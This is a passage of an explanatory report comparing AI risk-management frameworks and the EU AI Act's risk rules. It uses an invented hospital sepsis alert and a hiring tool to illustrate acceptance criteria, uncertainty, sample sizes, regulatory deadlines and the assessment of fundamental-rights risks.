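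The hospital should also ask whether the checks would be enough without the alert. If nurses who checked every patient every four hours would catch 95% of sepsis cases unaided, late treatment would seriously harm five patients a year. That is fewer than the 6.9 harmed with the alert, so the hospital would be better off without it.

### How the frameworks treat uncertainty

The table compares seven frameworks, two of which need an introduction. ISO 21448, the full standard that replaced ISO/PAS 21448, covers car systems whose design can fall short even when nothing malfunctions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and is meant for companies that develop models such as those behind chatbots. Its safety chapter covers models that could cause very large-scale ("systemic") harm.

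"Required" here means required of anyone who claims to follow the document. Only Article 9 is law.

| Framework | Required | Only advised | Left to the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Nothing | Set criteria early; try to understand uncertainty in the data, software, model and human involvement | The limits, and how to express uncertainty |
| ISO 14971 with ISO/TS 24971-2 | Criteria in the plan, including for risks whose probability nobody can estimate; a judgement on overall residual risk | Machine-learning hazards to consider; retraining triggers; drift checks | The limits, sample sizes and drift thresholds |
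| ISO 21448 | Acceptance criteria; evidence that the risk from known and unknown unsafe scenarios is low enough | Methods for finding scenarios; sample criteria | The limits, and how much testing is enough |
| NIST framework | Nothing | Record risks that nobody can yet measure, and the risk that remains | How much risk to tolerate |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks; judge residual risk acceptable, singly and overall | Nothing in the article itself | What counts as acceptable, and how to estimate it |
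| Draft prEN 18228 | Objective criteria for acceptability | Annexes on fundamental rights and on evidence for the criteria | The acceptable levels |
| EU code of practice | Criteria for each systemic risk, applied with a safety margin | Nothing on the margin's numerical size | How large the margin is |

None of the seven documents sets a general numerical limit on acceptable risk. That is understandable, since they cover everything from CV screening to cars, but it means two careful assessors can follow the same document and reach opposite decisions. NIST's framework advises safely stopping development or deployment when a risk is unacceptable, but the organisation decides whether it is.

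The frameworks differ most on harms that nobody has thought of. ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them. In the example alert, a patient with typical symptoms and complete records is a known safe scenario, while a patient whose vital signs are out of date is a known unsafe one. A renamed laboratory field is an unknown unsafe scenario until somebody discovers it. The fourth area contains safe scenarios that nobody has considered. Developers try to shrink both unsafe areas by fixing known problems and searching for unknown ones.

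Assessors can roughly estimate the chance of encountering a new kind of failure by counting the kinds they have seen only once. Suppose the hospital reviews 500 patients during a silent trial and finds several kinds of failure, five of which occurred only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next patient reveals a new kind of failure is about 5 ÷ 500, or 1%. That would be around 200 patients a year at this hospital. The method assumes that future patients resemble those in the trial, so it wouldn't account for failures caused by next year's new laboratory software.

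Article 9 covers less, because a provider has to deal only with risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable and that it can reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information. The 40 risk sources that Schnitzer and colleagues drew from the Act are a fair starting point for identifying the known risks. It is harder to say whether the provider should have foreseen that a ward manager would discharge patients with low scores. Once monitoring has revealed one such case, though, the provider has to evaluate the risk, because Article 9 also covers risks that emerge from data collected after a system goes on sale.

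The code of practice requires a safety margin to account for uncertainty. The margin has to allow for gaps in the tests, for models becoming more capable after testing, and for people getting around safeguards. Its size can decide whether a model is accepted. Suppose a developer accepts a model only if attempts to misuse it for some dangerous task succeed less than 10% of the time, and its testers succeed 6% of the time. If outsiders have typically doubled the testers' success rate on earlier models, the realistic figure is 12%, and the model fails. If the developer allowed for only a 50% increase, the figure would be 9%, and the model would pass.

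The code also covers who makes such decisions. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A hospital isn't subject to the code, but it could borrow the idea by requiring someone besides the manager who bought the alert to also approve it.

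### Naming a danger without measuring it

ISO/TS 24971-2, the specification on machine-learning medical devices, adds guidance to ISO 14971 but no requirements. NSF praises its table of 15 kinds of hazard, which gives possible harms and controls for each. Besides the drift thresholds and sample sizes mentioned earlier, NSF criticizes the specification for mentioning the reliability of data labels and the risks of choosing the wrong input features without discussing either in detail. A manufacturer could cite the specification at every clause and still have a risk file that would fail a serious review.

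NSF concede that this level of detail may be appropriate for a technical specification. No single drift threshold would suit both a sepsis alert and a skin cancer classifier. But that is a better excuse for omitting thresholds than for omitting methods, some of which are short. To measure sensitivity *s* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a provider needs about this many patients who have the condition:

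n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ m²

For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives about 246 patients with sepsis. The provider of the example alert tested it on 100 such patients, so its margin is about eight points. A reviewer could use the formula to ask why the provider stopped at 100, a question they might not raise if they knew only that sample size matters.

### The law and the draft standard in December 2026

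Article 9 doesn't bind providers yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems and set two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems used in sensitive areas that the AI Act lists in its Annex III. Employment is one of them, so this date would apply to a CV screening tool.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are part of products already subject to EU product law, or are such products themselves. The example alert would probably belong here, as medical device software.

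The regulation also exempts systems put on the market before the relevant date from the high-risk rules, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If retraining counts as a significant change, the exemption could give a provider a reason to delay retraining a model that needs it.

The regulation explains the delay by saying that standards and national authorities were not ready on time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. She mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline doesn't change. For an assessor, however, the extra time is useful only if the standards are ready before the new deadline.

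A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, once the EU has listed it in its Official Journal. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only the standard on quality management. The others, including prEN 18228 on risk management, were still in development.

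That draft went out for comment in May 2026. SFS (2026), the Finnish standards body, took comments until 9 July, and the German consultation closed in November. CEN-CENELEC plan to publish the standard on 30 March 2027, about eight months before the first high-risk duties apply. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards can skip the usual final vote if the consultation goes well, leaving comments to be addressed in the next version. If prEN 18228 skips that vote, its first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

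In the meantime, providers can work from existing standards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches Article 9 to several of them, including ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO 31000, but following them doesn't give providers the legal presumption of conformity.

Even the finished standard may settle less than providers hope, because the draft requires objective acceptance criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A hospital that accepts at most 10 serious harms could buy from a provider that accepts up to 30. How standards bodies write such rules has also drawn criticism. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) describes a request in late November for more openness in the process.

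### Whether probability times severity suits rights

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and applies this definition to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites an analysis by the EU's Joint Research Centre, which found that no other product standards of this type have to cover fundamental rights, and that covering them creates new problems for the bodies that check compliance.

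Some legal scholars, cited by Gasiola and colleagues, argue that measuring the value of a right is a contradiction. Their objection is similar to the earlier one about putting rights and injuries on one scale. The definitions in prEN 18228 partly support this view. An interference with a right doesn't require any loss, so someone who reads another person's private information without consent has interfered with her privacy even if there are no further consequences. The draft also recognises absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit. When the European Commission assessed the planned Act, it concluded that it couldn't put a monetary value on the impact on rights.

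On the other side, courts already measure interferences with rights. Gasiola and colleagues mention a case where an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Courts also have to decide how serious an interference is before they can judge whether it is proportionate. An assessor can rank interferences from minor to very serious without putting a price on them. Probability matters too, because every hiring method, including a human recruiter, has some chance of treating an applicant unfairly, and a rule that allowed no such chance would prohibit them all.

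But "probability" depends on what the assessor counts. If the CV screening tool has a one-in-1,000 chance of unfairly denying an applicant a placement, the risk for each applicant looks small. If 5,000 people apply each year, about five will be unfairly rejected, and the chance of at least one such rejection is over 99%. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it harder for a provider to report only the one-in-1,000 figure.

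Multiplying severity by probability can also rank a very severe harm below a trivial one. A harm with the maximum severity score of 1,000 and a one-in-a-million probability gets a risk of 0.001. A trivial harm with a severity score of 1 and a one-in-100 probability gets 0.01, ten times as much. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act instead puts severity first. For example, it bans the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in each case. Probability matters later, when a provider argues that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk in practice.

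Considering severity first can lead assessors to overlook minor harms that affect many people. If they set aside every minor harm before estimating its probability, they may never properly assess a social media feed that slightly worsens the mood of millions of people.

Gasiola and colleagues combine the severity-first approach with a balancing test, which weighs the risk against the system's purpose and the cost of regulation. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) also proposes estimating likelihood and severity, then weighing the resulting risk against the benefits. This weighing is difficult because the benefits often go to different people than the harms. Faster hiring helps the agency and its clients, but not a woman whom the tool ranks too low because of her sex.

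The formula therefore seems suitable for deciding how much testing a system needs and which interferences to tackle first. It is much less suitable for deciding that an interference is acceptable, because assessors must first determine whether the law permits it.

### A decision record for the example alert

A decision record shows later readers what the hospital knew, what it assumed and what would change its decision. This record continues the invented case, using the earlier version in which the alert detects 85% of sepsis cases in group A and 60% in group B.

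| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion, set before testing | For late treatment, the upper end of the 95% range must be below 10 serious harms a year. The best estimate for all causes must also be below 10. The rate of late treatment in group B must be no more than 1.5 times the rate in group A. |
| Range without extra controls | 3.4 to 15 serious harms a year from late treatment (1.3 to 29 if every value is at its limit). Group B's rate is 2.7 times group A's. **Fails.** |
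| Extra controls | A "no score" message when results are missing; warnings that repeat until someone acknowledges them; checks every four hours, and every two hours for group B |
| Range with extra controls | About 2 to 9 serious harms a year from late treatment; best estimate of 6.9 for all causes. Group B's rate is 1.3 times group A's. **Passes.** |
| Assumptions | With the checks, staff catch 70% to 90% of missed patients: about 75% in group A and 88% in group B. Late treatment seriously harms 5% to 20%. The pagers lose no more than 1% of warnings. The model doesn't change. |
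| Not included | Harms that nobody has thought of; any range for false alarms and data faults, because the hospital has too little data |
| Decision | Use the alert on adult general wards for 12 months, then decide again |
| Decided by | The medical director, after consulting night nurses and former patients |

The hospital also lists the results that would reopen the decision early:

| Monitoring result | Response |
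|---|---|
| 18 or more late treatments in three months, among patients the alert missed | Review the cases within a week and recalculate the range |
| Staff catch fewer than 70% of missed patients over three months | Add staff to the checks, or suspend use if that isn't possible |
| Lactate results stop arriving | Start the fallback checks the same day |
| The provider plans a new version | Compare the versions and agree rollback criteria before release |
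| Someone uses the scores for another purpose, such as discharging patients | Stop that use and reassess |
| A patient dies after a missed or lost warning | Investigate at once, whatever the totals show |

The figure of 18 is a compromise, because a lower trigger would catch a problem sooner but would also send staff to investigate more false alarms. The hospital expects about 10 such late treatments in three months. If that rate is right, chance alone will produce 18 or more in about one in 70 quarters. If the true rate has doubled, the count will reach 18 in about 70% of quarters. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 requires the Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, which should help providers writing similar plans under the AI Act.

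The weakest entry in the record is the assumption about the checks. The hospital hasn't tried them yet, and the alert passes only because of them. In the first three months, the alert should miss about 50 patients with sepsis, and staff should catch about 40 of them, or 80%. A sample that small has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If the checks made no difference and staff still caught only half of the missed patients, the sample would probably show it, but it couldn't reliably distinguish 80% from 75%.
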